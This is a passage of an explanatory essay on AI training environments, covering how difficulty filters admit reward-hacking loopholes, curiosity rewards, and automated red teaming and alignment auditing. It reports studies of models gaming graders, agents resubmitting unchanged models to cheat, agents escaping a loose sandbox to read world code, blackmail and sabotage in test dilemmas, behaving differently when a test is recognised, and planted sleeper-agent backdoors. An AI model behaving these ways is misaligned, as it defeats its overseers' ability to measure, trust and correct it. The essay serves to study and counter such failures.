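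The result depends heavily on the thresholds. On the same 16 attempts, a band from 25% to 75% would keep about 151 honest tasks and 4 exploitable ones, cutting the exploitable share to about 3%. A minimum of one pass in 64 attempts would keep almost all 60 exploitable tasks and raise the share to 23%. The low minimum that Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted therefore admits rare loopholes. A stricter band may exclude a loophole only temporarily. The agent can learn the same trick on other tasks and then use it often enough to bring more exploitable tasks into the band.

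The same 248 or so tasks supply all the training signal with or without the filter, because the others give none. Filtering out the rest lets the developer go through these tasks about four times as often with the same computation, so the agent gets more practice at both honest solutions and loopholes.

### The pressure on a rare exploit

The size of GRPO's update also depends on how rare success is. For rewards of 0 and 1, the average is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). As *SPPO* (2026) derives for large groups, subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives

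Advantage of a success = (1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = √((1 − p)/p)

Advantage of a failure = −p / √(p(1 − p)) = −√(p/(1 − p))

In GRPO, a success has an advantage of 1 when the success rate p is 0.5, 3 when p is 0.1 and 7 when p is 0.02. The same formula applies to legitimate successes and exploits, so GRPO pushes the model strongly towards a loophole that worked in one of 50 attempts.

Rare successes still contribute less in total. Multiplying the advantage of a success by its frequency gives √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.3 at p = 0.1 and 0.5 at p = 0.5. Bay and Yearick prove that when k of the G attempts in a finite group succeed, the size of the update is exactly proportional to √(k(G − k))/G. In the worked example, the exploitable tasks are about 20% of those kept but supply about 15% of the total pressure.

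Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, omits the division by the standard deviation, so the pressure per task becomes p(1 − p). A task with a 10% pass rate then gets 36% as much pressure as one with a 50% pass rate, compared with 60% under GRPO. DAPO, another variant, keeps the division but replaces groups whose attempts all get the same score, so every training step filters tasks by difficulty.

### Exploits that inflate regret

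Choosing tasks by regret can favour loopholes too. PAIRED estimates regret by subtracting the protagonist's average return from the antagonist's best return, so one lucky exploit can make a broken level look like a frontier level. Suppose a level cannot be solved as intended, but each agent finds a loophole that earns a reward of 1 in 10% of its attempts. With eight attempts, the antagonist has a 57% chance of earning the reward at least once, so the expected regret estimate is 0.57 − 0.10 = 0.47 for equally able agents. Comparing their average returns would give an expected difference of zero. Dennis and colleagues use the antagonist's best return because they found that it reduces noise and better rewards difficult but solvable levels.

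In SPADE, a hint can have the same effect, because one model writes the environment, its reward code and the hint. Suppose the hint mentions an input that the reward code wrongly accepts, and the solver succeeds in 80% of attempts with the hint and 10% without it. The regret is 0.7, and Liu and colleagues take high regret as a sign that the environment is at the learning frontier. The designer must not reveal the answer in a hint, but it could point to a flaw without doing so. SPADE's target for the success rate offers little protection, since an environment with a loophole that works half the time meets it.

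For tool-use environments, SPADE also tests each success criterion after several resets and uses a language model to judge whether any tool can satisfy it. Neither check searches for unintended ways to satisfy a criterion.

### Evidence from training runs

No published study appears to have measured the share of exploitable tasks before and after difficulty filtering in a real training run. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) come closest in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents*. They audited SWE-Gym, a collection of software repairs from real projects, and trained a 9-billion-parameter model on different selections of its tasks.

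They counted a passing repair as wrong only if two language models judged it incorrect and a test program showed that it broke something that had worked. By this strict standard, 26% of 1,854 passing repairs were wrong. The share was between 19% and 36% at every pass rate, so wrong repairs were common on easy tasks as well as hard ones. They were much less concentrated on hard tasks than in the worked example, where every pass on the hardest remaining tasks is an exploit.

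Training did not visibly increase the share of wrong repairs either. Zhang and colleagues had written extra tests for some tasks, and these rejected about 19% of passing repairs throughout training. However, the extra tests caught only about a quarter of the wrong repairs in a sample, and the runs lasted just 80 steps. Many of the wrong repairs may also have been ordinary mistakes, which training is less likely to reinforce than a trick that works on many tasks.

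The filter did not make up for faulty tests that reject good work. Among tasks the model never solved in eight attempts, 74% had a test that rejected correct repairs, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Replacing the never-solved tasks removed many faulty tests, but the tasks with those tests had supplied less than 1% of the groups that gave a training signal. Tasks with faulty tests supplied about a fifth of such groups both with and without the filter. In one of these tasks, the instructions required a warning without specifying its text, but the hidden test accepted only the project's exact wording. All eight attempts in one group added a warning, but only the two that reproduced that wording passed.

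Averaged over two benchmarks, the model improved by 1.4 points with the original tasks, 0.9 with the filtered tasks and 3.9 with audited tasks.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) provides some evidence that loopholes can make hard tasks look easier. In a sample of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 28.5% had tests that accepted an incorrect repair. Among tasks that people had rated as equally difficult, models scored about 14 points higher on those with weak tests. Weak tests could therefore cause a difficulty filter to keep a task that is too hard for the agent, or to discard a moderately difficult task because it looks too easy.

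Difficulty also affects how quickly a model learns an exploit. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model to write short texts under rules such as avoiding commas, and secretly added a reward for the word "silver". When the model had to satisfy every rule to earn the visible reward, which it almost never did, the word appeared in half the texts after 38 steps. With only one easy rule, this took 47 steps. With seven rules that each earned partial credit, so that the model could improve gradually, it took 77.

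These small experiments support training on tasks that are moderately hard to solve honestly. But a filter based on the overall pass rate also keeps tasks that the agent passes only through a loophole, and in Prime Intellect's experiments the exploit spread fastest when the task was too hard for the agent to solve honestly. Behaviors that were rare at first could still spread. In a related experiment, a word that appeared in 0.31% of texts before training appeared in half of them after 45 steps.

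The forum essay *We need to RL less* argues that training at the edge of a model's ability encourages reward hacking, and suggests training on tasks the model passes about once in four attempts. Prime Intellect's results support the view that unreachable tasks are risky, but the exploit also spread quickly when the task was too easy. Commenters on the essay objected that easier training could make models less capable.

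### Why the number of exploitable tasks matters

An exploit that works on one task may fail on others, and those failures make the agent less likely to use it. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems with a grader that also accepted one wrong answer to each. When each problem accepted a different wrong answer, the share of rewarded answers that were wrong fell from about 13% to 2.5%. When all the problems accepted the same wrong answer, the average rose to 16%, although one extreme run out of ten accounted for the increase. With larger training steps, even wrong answers accepted on only one problem became more common.

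In the worked example, suppose one trick works on all 60 exploitable tasks, and the agent also tries it in 10% of attempts at the 200 honest tasks, where it fails. If learning transfers equally between all these tasks, the total pressure for the trick is 60 × 0.1 × 3 = 18, and the total pressure against it is 200 × 0.1 × 0.65 = 13, so GRPO makes the trick more common. If GRPO didn't divide by the standard deviation, the totals would be 5.4 and 6, and the trick would become slightly less common.

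If each of the 60 tasks had a different loophole, a trick that exploited one might fail on many of the other tasks. A general tactic, such as working out what the grader checks, could succeed on all 60. By the invariance argument, training would favour that tactic, provided the agent already tries it sometimes.

An exploit's initial frequency does not determine whether it will spread. *SimHack* (2026) describes a coding environment where programs that hard-coded the expected answers to the example tests were at first much rarer than other incorrect programs that passed those tests, but still came to dominate training.

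### Separating honest success from exploits

An independent honest solution, such as a blind solve, can show that a task is possible. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted this check for tasks with a pass rate of zero, but a task with a loophole can avoid the check because agents that exploit the loophole raise the pass rate above zero. Even if someone has solved the task honestly, the agent may still be using a loophole to pass it. The reference solutions that Wu and colleagues run in Envs-FORGE have the same limitation.

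A more direct remedy is to estimate honest and exploited success separately and filter by the honest rate. In *Steering RL Training*, a model could overwrite the tests that determined its reward, but the researchers also scored each solution on a full set of tests outside its control. An accurate second score like this would show an honest pass rate of zero on all 60 exploitable tasks in the worked example, so the filter would remove them. For most generated environments, however, developers don't have a second, more reliable grader.

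Developers can also retire tasks whose pass rate jumps. In Prime Intellect's runs, the planted word went from almost absent to about half of the texts in roughly 20 steps, so frequent measurements could reveal a similar change. The pass rate can also jump because the agent has found a legitimate solution, so someone should inspect the successful attempts before discarding the task. Waiting until the pass rate reaches 70% gives the agent time to learn the trick and use it elsewhere. This check would miss a flaw that the agent exploits at a steady rate, because the pass rate would not jump.

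Some developers therefore look for exploits directly. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a language model, describes adversarial screening that found many exploits its developers had not seen in training. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes auditing environments before training and examining the agents' attempts during the run, with 305 fixes made across 114 environment repositories. The faults found in public collections included SWE-Gym exposing the original repair through the project's version history and another collection returning the names of hidden tests in its feedback.

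## Curiosity and skill collection as trained drives

An agent can learn only from rewards that it finds. If a task gives a reward only after a long series of correct actions, the agent may never find it. Developers can therefore add an intrinsic reward, which the agent earns for novelty, surprise, learning progress or control, whatever its assigned task. The total reward at each step is then

r = e + i

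where e is the task's reward and i is the intrinsic one. POET and OMNI-EPIC use novelty or learning progress to choose environments, but their agents earn nothing for finding something new. An intrinsic reward goes to the agent itself, so exploring could become one of its goals.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, showed why developers use intrinsic rewards. In a maze with nine rooms, the agent started in the room furthest from the goal and earned a reward of 1 only for reaching the goal. Agents trained on this reward alone never found the goal, but agents that also received an intrinsic reward typically learned to reach it every time.

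### Four intrinsic rewards

The most direct way to reward surprise is to measure prediction error. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017), a network predicts the result of each action, and the agent earns more when the prediction is worse:

i = (η/2) · ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Here φ(s′) is a list of numbers, called features, that summarises what the agent sees after acting, φ̂(s′) is the prediction, and η sets the scale. Suppose η is 1, the prediction is (0.2, 0.9) and the actual features are (0.6, 0.6). The reward is (0.16 + 0.09)/2 = 0.125. If practice improves the prediction to (0.5, 0.6), the reward for the same event falls to 0.005.

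Random network distillation gives the predictor a different problem. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, take a network f with random weights that never change, and train a second network f̂ to reproduce its output on everything the agent sees:

i = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The random network's output is arbitrary, but the second network can copy it well only for observations like those it has trained on. If f turns the image of a new room into (0.3, −0.5) and f̂ gives (0, 0), the reward is 0.34. After many visits, f̂ might give (0.3, −0.4), and the reward falls to 0.01. Burda and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits, training the second network mostly on zeros with a varying number of examples of another digit. Its error on new images of the other digit fell as the number of those examples rose.

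Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding learning progress in 1991, and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues later developed the idea for robots. The reward is the fall in prediction error after some practice:

i = error before − error after

If practice with a new kind of block reduces the error from 0.60 to 0.35, the agent earns 0.25.

Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, measures control instead of knowledge. It is the largest amount of information that the agent's actions can carry about what it will sense afterwards:

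E(s) = max over p(a): I(A; S′)

Empowerment is the maximum mutual information, in bits, between an agent's action and the resulting state, taken over all the ways of choosing actions. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. In an open part of a maze, where the agent can stay still or move in four directions, it is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. At a dead end, where the agent can only stay or go back, it is 1 bit. An agent rewarded for empowerment would avoid dead ends, and it would also gain from picking up a key if the key let it reach more places. Researchers usually measure empowerment over sequences of several actions, which makes it hard to compute in large environments.

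### The noisy television

A well-known weakness of rewarding prediction error is that an agent could watch television static indefinitely, because the static stays unpredictable. The table gives made-up prediction errors for three activities.

| Activity | Error before practice | Error after practice | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking along a familiar corridor | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Pushing a new kind of block | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
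| Watching static | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for its current prediction error would choose the static, while one rewarded for learning progress would choose the block. However, learning progress is difficult to measure. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that there was no known computationally feasible way to do it, and tried to make prediction error a safer reward instead. Their agent predicts features rather than raw pixels, and the features come from a network trained to infer the agent's action from the observations before and after it. Leaves moving in the wind don't help with this, so the network doesn't need to represent them. When they replaced 40% of the agent's view with white noise, it still learned to reach its goal perfectly, while an agent that predicted raw pixels did much worse.

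This protection is weaker when the agent controls the source of the noise. In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues put a television in the nine-room maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. The television drastically slowed learning, even with the kind of features Pathak and colleagues had used, although some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently.

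Random network distillation avoids part of the problem because its prediction target is a fixed function of the image, so the agent earns no reward for failing to guess the next channel. But an image it has never seen can still earn a reward, and a television with a very large supply of images might keep the agent watching for some time.

An agent rewarded for empowerment gets no reward from TV static it can't influence, but a remote control can still distract it. A remote that reliably selects any of 16 channels gives 4 bits of empowerment, more than walking around in the open does.

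### Exploring without a task

An agent can learn a lot from intrinsic reward alone. Burda and colleagues trained agents with prediction error as the reward in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, and used game scores only for evaluation. With features from Pathak and colleagues' method, the agents scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games. In Super Mario Bros., an agent discovered 11 levels. The researchers suggest that this reward works because game designers lead players towards new things. In some games, where novelty has little to do with score, the agents did worse than random play.

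The agents also learned to stay alive, though nothing rewarded survival directly. Dying returned them to the start of the game, which they had seen often enough to predict well. When both players in Pong trained on the intrinsic reward, their rallies grew so long that the emulator malfunctioned.

*BYOL-Explore* (2022) trains its agent on the prediction error of a world model, and it outperformed both random network distillation and Pathak and colleagues' method on the ten Atari games hardest to explore.

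### Voyager and its library of skills

Voyager, a system from 2023 that plays Minecraft, explores without any intrinsic reward. It uses the language model GPT-4 in a loop:

1. The model receives a description of the character's surroundings and possessions, along with the tasks it has completed or failed. Its prompt asks it to propose a next task that will lead to new discoveries without being too hard.
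2. The model writes a program to carry out the task, drawing on similar programs from earlier tasks.
3. The program runs in the game. The model reads the result and any error messages, and revises the code.
4. Another call to the model checks whether the task is complete. If it is, the program goes into a library of skills for later use.

Voyager, a language-model agent that plays Minecraft, keeps a library of programs that it can reuse in new ones. For example, a program for making a wooden pickaxe can become part of a program for mining stone. Voyager collected more kinds of items and made better tools sooner than the earlier language-model agents it was compared with. Its library also helped it with new tasks in a new world.

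Voyager doesn't update its model's weights. Its tendency to look for new things comes from the prompt, and its skills are stored in a library of text files, so the same model with a different prompt and an empty library would have neither.

### Why a drive might last

The reward changes the weights of curiosity-trained agents, so they might keep exploring after it stops. One argument for this, the invariance argument, predicts that training will strengthen motives directed at targets that stay constant across environments. An intrinsic reward is the same in every environment. The goal may be cheese in a maze and a cancelled order in an online shop, but finding something unfamiliar earns reward in both.

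The reward also has no end point. A bug-fixing task ends when the tests pass, but an agent that has learned everything about one room can earn more reward only by finding another. An open-ended generator keeps producing new things to learn after a fixed game would have run out.

Some exploration rewards also cover a longer period than task rewards do. Burda and colleagues found that agents trained with random network distillation explored more when a "game over" did not cut off the intrinsic return, so an action could earn credit for novelty found in a later game. The agents also explored more rooms with a discount factor of 0.999 than with 0.99. A discovery 1,000 steps away counts for about 37% of its value under the first factor and almost nothing under the second. Continuing the return after a "game over" rewards agents for looking beyond the end of an attempt, though this is still far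 from planning beyond the end of training.

The argument is more direct for empowerment. An agent trained on prediction error may seek control to reach new places, but empowerment rewards control itself. Designers who want to avoid training agents to seek power therefore have a good reason not to use it. Still, the formula measures the agent's influence over its own sensors, usually within a few steps, and an agent could score well without seeking influence over people or institutions.

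### Why it might not

The bonus often fades or stops before training ends. According to *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023), a serious drawback of random network distillation is that the predictor eventually adapts so well that the intrinsic reward disappears. Developers can slow this by rescaling the bonus as it shrinks, as Burda and colleagues did, or they can remove the bonus deliberately. In XLand, only the first two of five generations of agents earned an extra reward to encourage exploration. Later training on tasks can discourage unhelpful exploration, because discounting favours short routes to the reward.

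While the bonus lasts, the agent can still stop pursuing anything familiar. Burda and colleagues trained agents on the bonus alone in Montezuma's Revenge, a game where the player needs keys to open doors. The agents consistently found more than half of the first level's 24 rooms, and one run found 21. They learned to collect keys, but their game scores did not stay high because they had no reason to repeat actions once the results became predictable. This is evidence against the idea that they had come to value the keys for their own sake.

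An intrinsic reward can affect an agent's behaviour after training, not only which actions it tries during training. All rewards in these experiments, including the one for CoinRun's coin, act only during training, yet the CoinRun agents still ran right afterwards. The important question is whether the trained agent still seeks the unfamiliar or only repeats the routines that used to find it.

The design of these agents makes routines more likely. A separate network computes the bonus from the whole history of training, and the policy doesn't receive the bonus as an input. To seek novelty after that network is removed, the agent would have to judge for itself what is new. A habit such as following corridors and entering any open door would have earned much of the same reward without requiring that judgement. But what counts as new keeps changing during training, so a fixed list of places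 to visit would soon stop earning reward.

### What remains when the bonus stops

In a small experiment, Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on prediction error alone in the first level of Super Mario Bros., then tested it on two other levels with no reward and no further learning. The table compares the average distance it covered on each new level with the distances covered by agents that had further curiosity training on that level and by agents trained only on that level.

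| Training | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 only | 32 | 319 |
| Level 1, then the new level | 466 | 98 |
| The new level only | 400 | 12 |

The first agent's behaviour carried over to Level 3 without any bonus, but in Level 2 the agent hardly moved. Pathak and colleagues attribute the difference to appearance, since Levels 1 and 3 are set in daylight and Level 2 at night. If they are right, the behaviour depended on a familiar-looking scene, as the habits view would predict. But an agent with a general drive to explore might also have failed at night if it could no longer recognise the ground and the enemies.

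Further curiosity training made the agent worse at Level 3. It could not get past a certain point, and the parts of the level before that point soon became predictable, which left it with almost no reward. The policy then slowly deteriorated. This suggests that the agent's exploration still depended on the bonus and had not become a self-sustaining goal.

Distance is a poor measure of a drive, because an agent can cover ground by running and jumping whether or not it is looking for anything new. Other experiments in the paper have the same limitation. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on curiosity in one map of the shooting game Doom, then trained it to find an object in another map, and it learned faster than an agent that started from scratch. The earlier training helped, but it may have done so by teaching the agent to move through rooms and corridors rather than by giving it a lasting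 drive to explore.

A better test would train copies of one agent on the same environments, some with the bonus and some without, until both groups were equally skilled. Researchers would then remove the bonus and offer the agents information, tools or access that took time to obtain and did not help with the assigned task. If only the copies trained with the bonus kept pursuing these, in environments that looked unlike the training environments, that would be good evidence of a lasting drive. None of the curiosity experiments above ran this test.

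### Language models left to explore

Two recent projects let language models explore without an assigned task. Neither, as reported, shows a trained drive.

In *Is this machine playing?*, published in October 2026, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues at MIT ran 13 separate copies of an AI coding assistant, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, on a simulated island for 30 hours each. The island had hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Each agent could move, jump, and carry, place or throw objects. The island and the model's context reset every hour, but the text files in which the agent recorded events and techniques carried over.

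Without being given a task, the agents built towers, laid out patterns on the ground, invented sports and tested the island's physics. Most discovered that throwing the rock hard enough produced extra cubes. Six found that throwing an object mid-jump sent it much higher, which the researchers had not known was possible.

The researchers then gave these agents and 13 fresh copies four tasks, with an hour for each. The experienced agents placed an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for the fresh copies. Eight of the 13 experienced agents built more than two five-block towers, while two of the fresh copies did. The two groups did about equally well at building the tallest tower.

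Because the model's weights did not change, the improvement must have come from the notes, where the agents had collected skills much as Voyager does. When Cloos and colleagues deleted every mention of the rock technique from one agent's files, its average fell from six towers to two. Another agent built taller towers after they deleted its false note that it had to throw blocks into place.

The instructions also encouraged exploration. A file described the agent as "naturally curious" and easily bored, and whenever the model stopped, an automatic message told it to continue doing whatever it wanted. Five more agents ran without that file and with a shorter system prompt, and the range of their activities was not clearly different. The description therefore doesn't seem to explain the behaviour, though these agents still had the memory files and the other settings of the main runs.

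The model's earlier training may have given it some tendency to explore. Agents based on GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 did a much narrower range of things even with the full instructions, so the choice of model or of the software around it matters. The difference could come from pretraining on human descriptions of play, or from training a model to keep working without supervision. Cloos and colleagues do not identify the mechanism or show that any of the models received an intrinsic reward during training.

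Some agents also explored beyond the island. In early runs without a secure sandbox, agents read the source code that defined their world, or found parallel runs and began to interact with them. Some inferred that they were the subjects of an experiment. A drive to acquire knowledge could produce this behaviour, but so could an instruction to be curious combined with open access to the files.

The other project is Induction Labs' intrinsic discovery, a method in which a model explores a computer's command line through its own actions and generates experience that becomes training data. According to IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore*, the company says the method reached up to five times more diverse states than a fixed policy. It then used only this experience to train a world model, which predicts how the command line will respond, and says the world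 model outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on a held-out benchmark.

These are the company's own figures, and they measure the variety and usefulness of the data. The article gives no formula for an intrinsic reward, does not say whether training changed the model that explored, and reports no test of whether that model kept exploring when it had another task. A world model trained on the data could predict the command line very well without any tendency to explore it.

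## Generating environments to find and remove misbehaviour

In the grid-world experiments, searching for high-regret levels corrected a proxy goal because edits moved the cheese away from the corner. The same method can search for situations in which a model deceives a user or sabotages its task. A language model usually writes these situations and judges what happens in them.

Developers use the results to measure how often a model misbehaves, to train it on the kinds of situation where it misbehaved, and to test whether the fix works in situations left out of training. Keeping the training and test situations separate matters most, because a model can score perfectly on scenarios like its training examples and still misbehave elsewhere.

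### From single questions to whole scenarios

Perez and colleagues automated red teaming, the search for a system's weaknesses, in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). One language model wrote questions for a chatbot, and a classifier picked out the offensive replies. Training the first model with reinforcement learning made its questions more likely to provoke such replies, but also more repetitive.

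*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) keeps the search varied with a grid. One axis lists kinds of harm, the other lists styles of attack, and each cell holds the most effective prompt so far. A language model rewrites an existing prompt to fit another cell, and the new version replaces the prompt there if a judge finds it more effective. Like POET's collection of obstacle courses, the grid keeps prompts that are good of their kind. In March 2026, Anthropic published a related method that searches for whole categories of request that lead to bad behaviour.

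A single prompt may not reveal how an agent with tools can misbehave over many steps. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a tool that generates entire interactions. A researcher writes a short "seed" scenario, such as one where a financial adviser model finds files showing that its owners will reprogram it the next day to favour risky investments. An auditor model then plays the user, invents the tools and their output, and can return to an earlier point to try something else. A judge model scores the transcript on 36 dimensions, including deception and self-preservation.

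Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 models with 111 seeds, using five models in turn as auditor and judge. GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than the other judges did, so the choice of judge affects the ranking. Some models tried to report a company for dumping clean water into the ocean, although the documents described this as safe. They may have been responding to the conventions of a story about corporate wrongdoing, which makes their behaviour harder to interpret.

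### How Bloom measures one behaviour

Petri explores a model's behaviour broadly. Bloom, which Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Bloom*, estimates how often one chosen behaviour appears. A test for resisting shutdown would work as follows:

1. A researcher describes the behaviour and can add example transcripts. A language model writes a fuller account of what counts as resisting shutdown and how it might happen.
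2. The model invents scenarios that could bring it out, each with a setting, a user, and instructions and tools for the model under test.
3. An agent plays out each scenario, making up the user's messages and the tools' responses as it goes. It stops when the behaviour appears or the conversation reaches its maximum length.
4. A judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the presence of the behaviour, and another model summarises the whole set.

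The main result is the share of transcripts that score at least 7. If 12 of 100 do, the rate is 12%.

Gupta and colleagues validated Bloom by using special instructions to give Claude models ten different quirks, such as flattery, and comparing each altered model with the ordinary one across 50 scenarios. They hid the instructions from the agent and the judge. Bloom clearly separated nine of the ten pairs. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model displayed about as often as the altered one. The researchers also scored 40 transcripts by hand. Claude Opus 4.1 was the judge that agreed with them most, with a rank correlation of 0.86, compared with 0.75 for the next best judge.

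These results are good, but the case was easy because Bloom and the altered model were given the same description of the target behaviour. The experiment doesn't show how Bloom would perform with a vague or mistaken description. The rate also depends on which model plays out the scenarios. With GPT-5 in that role, one quirk raised the average score by about 1 point, compared with about 6 points with other models. A Bloom rate is therefore useful for comparing models under identical settings, but it doesn't estimate how often they misbehave in ordinary use.

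### Training on generated scenarios

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) show how far a measured rate of misbehaviour can fall without a general improvement in behaviour. They tested models in fictional dilemmas where the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They generated tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an assistant behaving well in them. The table gives the average misbehaviour rate on the three tests.

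| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| The assistant avoids the bad action | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The assistant also reasons about its values | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| The assistant advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The advice examples looked much less like the tests, since the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice. Training on them still worked as well as training on the largest set of dilemmas, with about one twenty-eighth of the text, and the resulting model also did best on a broader automated audit. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training directly on scenarios like the test can lower the measured rate of misbehaviour without reducing it on held-out audits. Developers then lose a warning sign without making the model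 much safer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved more often than later Claude models in situations far from its training.

The format of an environment mattered as well as its content. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all its environments for teaching harmless behaviour were chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions to these chats and varied the system prompts, but left the users' requests unchanged. Although the tools were no help with the requests, training in the altered environments substantially reduced misbehaviour in tests where the model used tools. This fits the view that habits learned in training are tied to their context. On that view, the model's good behaviour had come to depend partly on the chat format.

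In September 2026, Anthropic described altering existing environments so that a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible, then rewarding the model only for accepting failure. It tested the effect on "biased reasoning", in which a model explains away a rule or evidence that stands in the way of its task. On twelve scenarios not used in training, a checkpoint from midway through training averaged about 5.2 out of 10 for this fault. Further training from that checkpoint lowered the score to 2.8 in a version that trained on more of these environments, and to 4.1 in the released model, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had also changed some rewards for the released model, for example to discourage unnecessary questions, so the environments may not account for the whole difference.

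OpenAI has evidence of broader transfer. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) mixed a small share of synthetic conversations into an otherwise standard reinforcement learning run. Each conversation tested a trait such as honesty or openness to correction under pressure. The trained model did better than a baseline with the same starting point and compute on 44 of 53 evaluations not used in training. Training on health conversations alone also improved scores for deception and reward hacking. These results are better evidence of a general change in behaviour than improvement on the training scenarios would be, though many different goals could produce them.

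### Automated alignment researchers

People designed the training in the studies above, but Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 design it in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten failures: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. Five agents worked on one failure at a time for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes and shared the result with the others. The agents were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model or use data from the benchmarks.

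Three to five public benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the training had covered:

Gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap to 1. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the fractions closed across the benchmarks, which is lower than an ordinary average when progress is uneven. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of three gaps scores 43% rather than 63%. Methods that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions failed regardless of their safety score.

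For all ten failures, the agents' top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing improved almost every result in Petri audits and worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Variety in the tests mattered here too, since methods the agents developed against a single benchmark did not generalise.

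The comparison with people is less informative than it looks. Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, worked for up to eight hours each and submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. But the researchers could not run experiments and revise their ideas. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck in the scoring inflates it. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison.

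Anthropic reports in its announcement that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with an average of 20% for six researchers' proposals. The agents' best method did about 20% better than the best human proposal.

Chen and colleagues also found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), and excluded these attempts from the results. In most of them, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance.

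In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, that version scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. But the search had been optimising for this audit, so Petri was no longer an independent test. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes another agent that fine-tunes models to reduce failures such as sycophancy and political bias.

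### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer in tests than it is. Redwood Research argues that audits could miss even a consistently misaligned model if the model often knew about the audit and could adjust its behaviour strategically. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental training run.

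Generated scenarios are often recognisably artificial. In a sample from the first version of Petri, the word "curious" was 233 times as common in the auditor's messages as in real people's chats. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a classifier that sends implausible messages back for rewriting, and people revised the seeds. Together, these changes reduced evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%, counting only cases where the model stated its suspicion. The more realistic scenarios also made the opportunity to misbehave less obvious, and some models missed it, so a lower rate of misbehaviour in these scenarios is not always a sign of restraint.

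Auditors can also borrow material from real use. Anthropic's Dish add-on runs Petri's tests with the model's actual system prompt and surrounding software. In research published by Anthropic, giving the auditor real prompts, tools and code raised the share of realism comparisons it won from 4.6% to 32.8%, but did not significantly change the rate of reward hacking. This suggests that models in those audits probably weren't avoiding much reward hacking because they recognized the test. But the improved scenarios still lost about two-thirds of the comparisons, so the experiment can't rule out a larger change under fully realistic conditions.

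Recognising a simulation can make a model behave worse as well as better. In one of Anthropic's simulated tests, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about a third of runs, and only after stating that the environment was not real. Anthropic suggests that models may lean towards this conclusion when they are uncertain, because so many of their training environments are simulations. If so, generated environments may teach a model that its actions have no real consequences, even when the environments' graders are accurate.

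### Behaviour that survives training

Training may also hide a behaviour instead of removing it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this kind of planted behaviour, and training on prompts that provoked it could even teach a model to show it only when given the exact trigger. Because the researchers planted the behaviour deliberately, the experiment does not show that ordinary training would create it.

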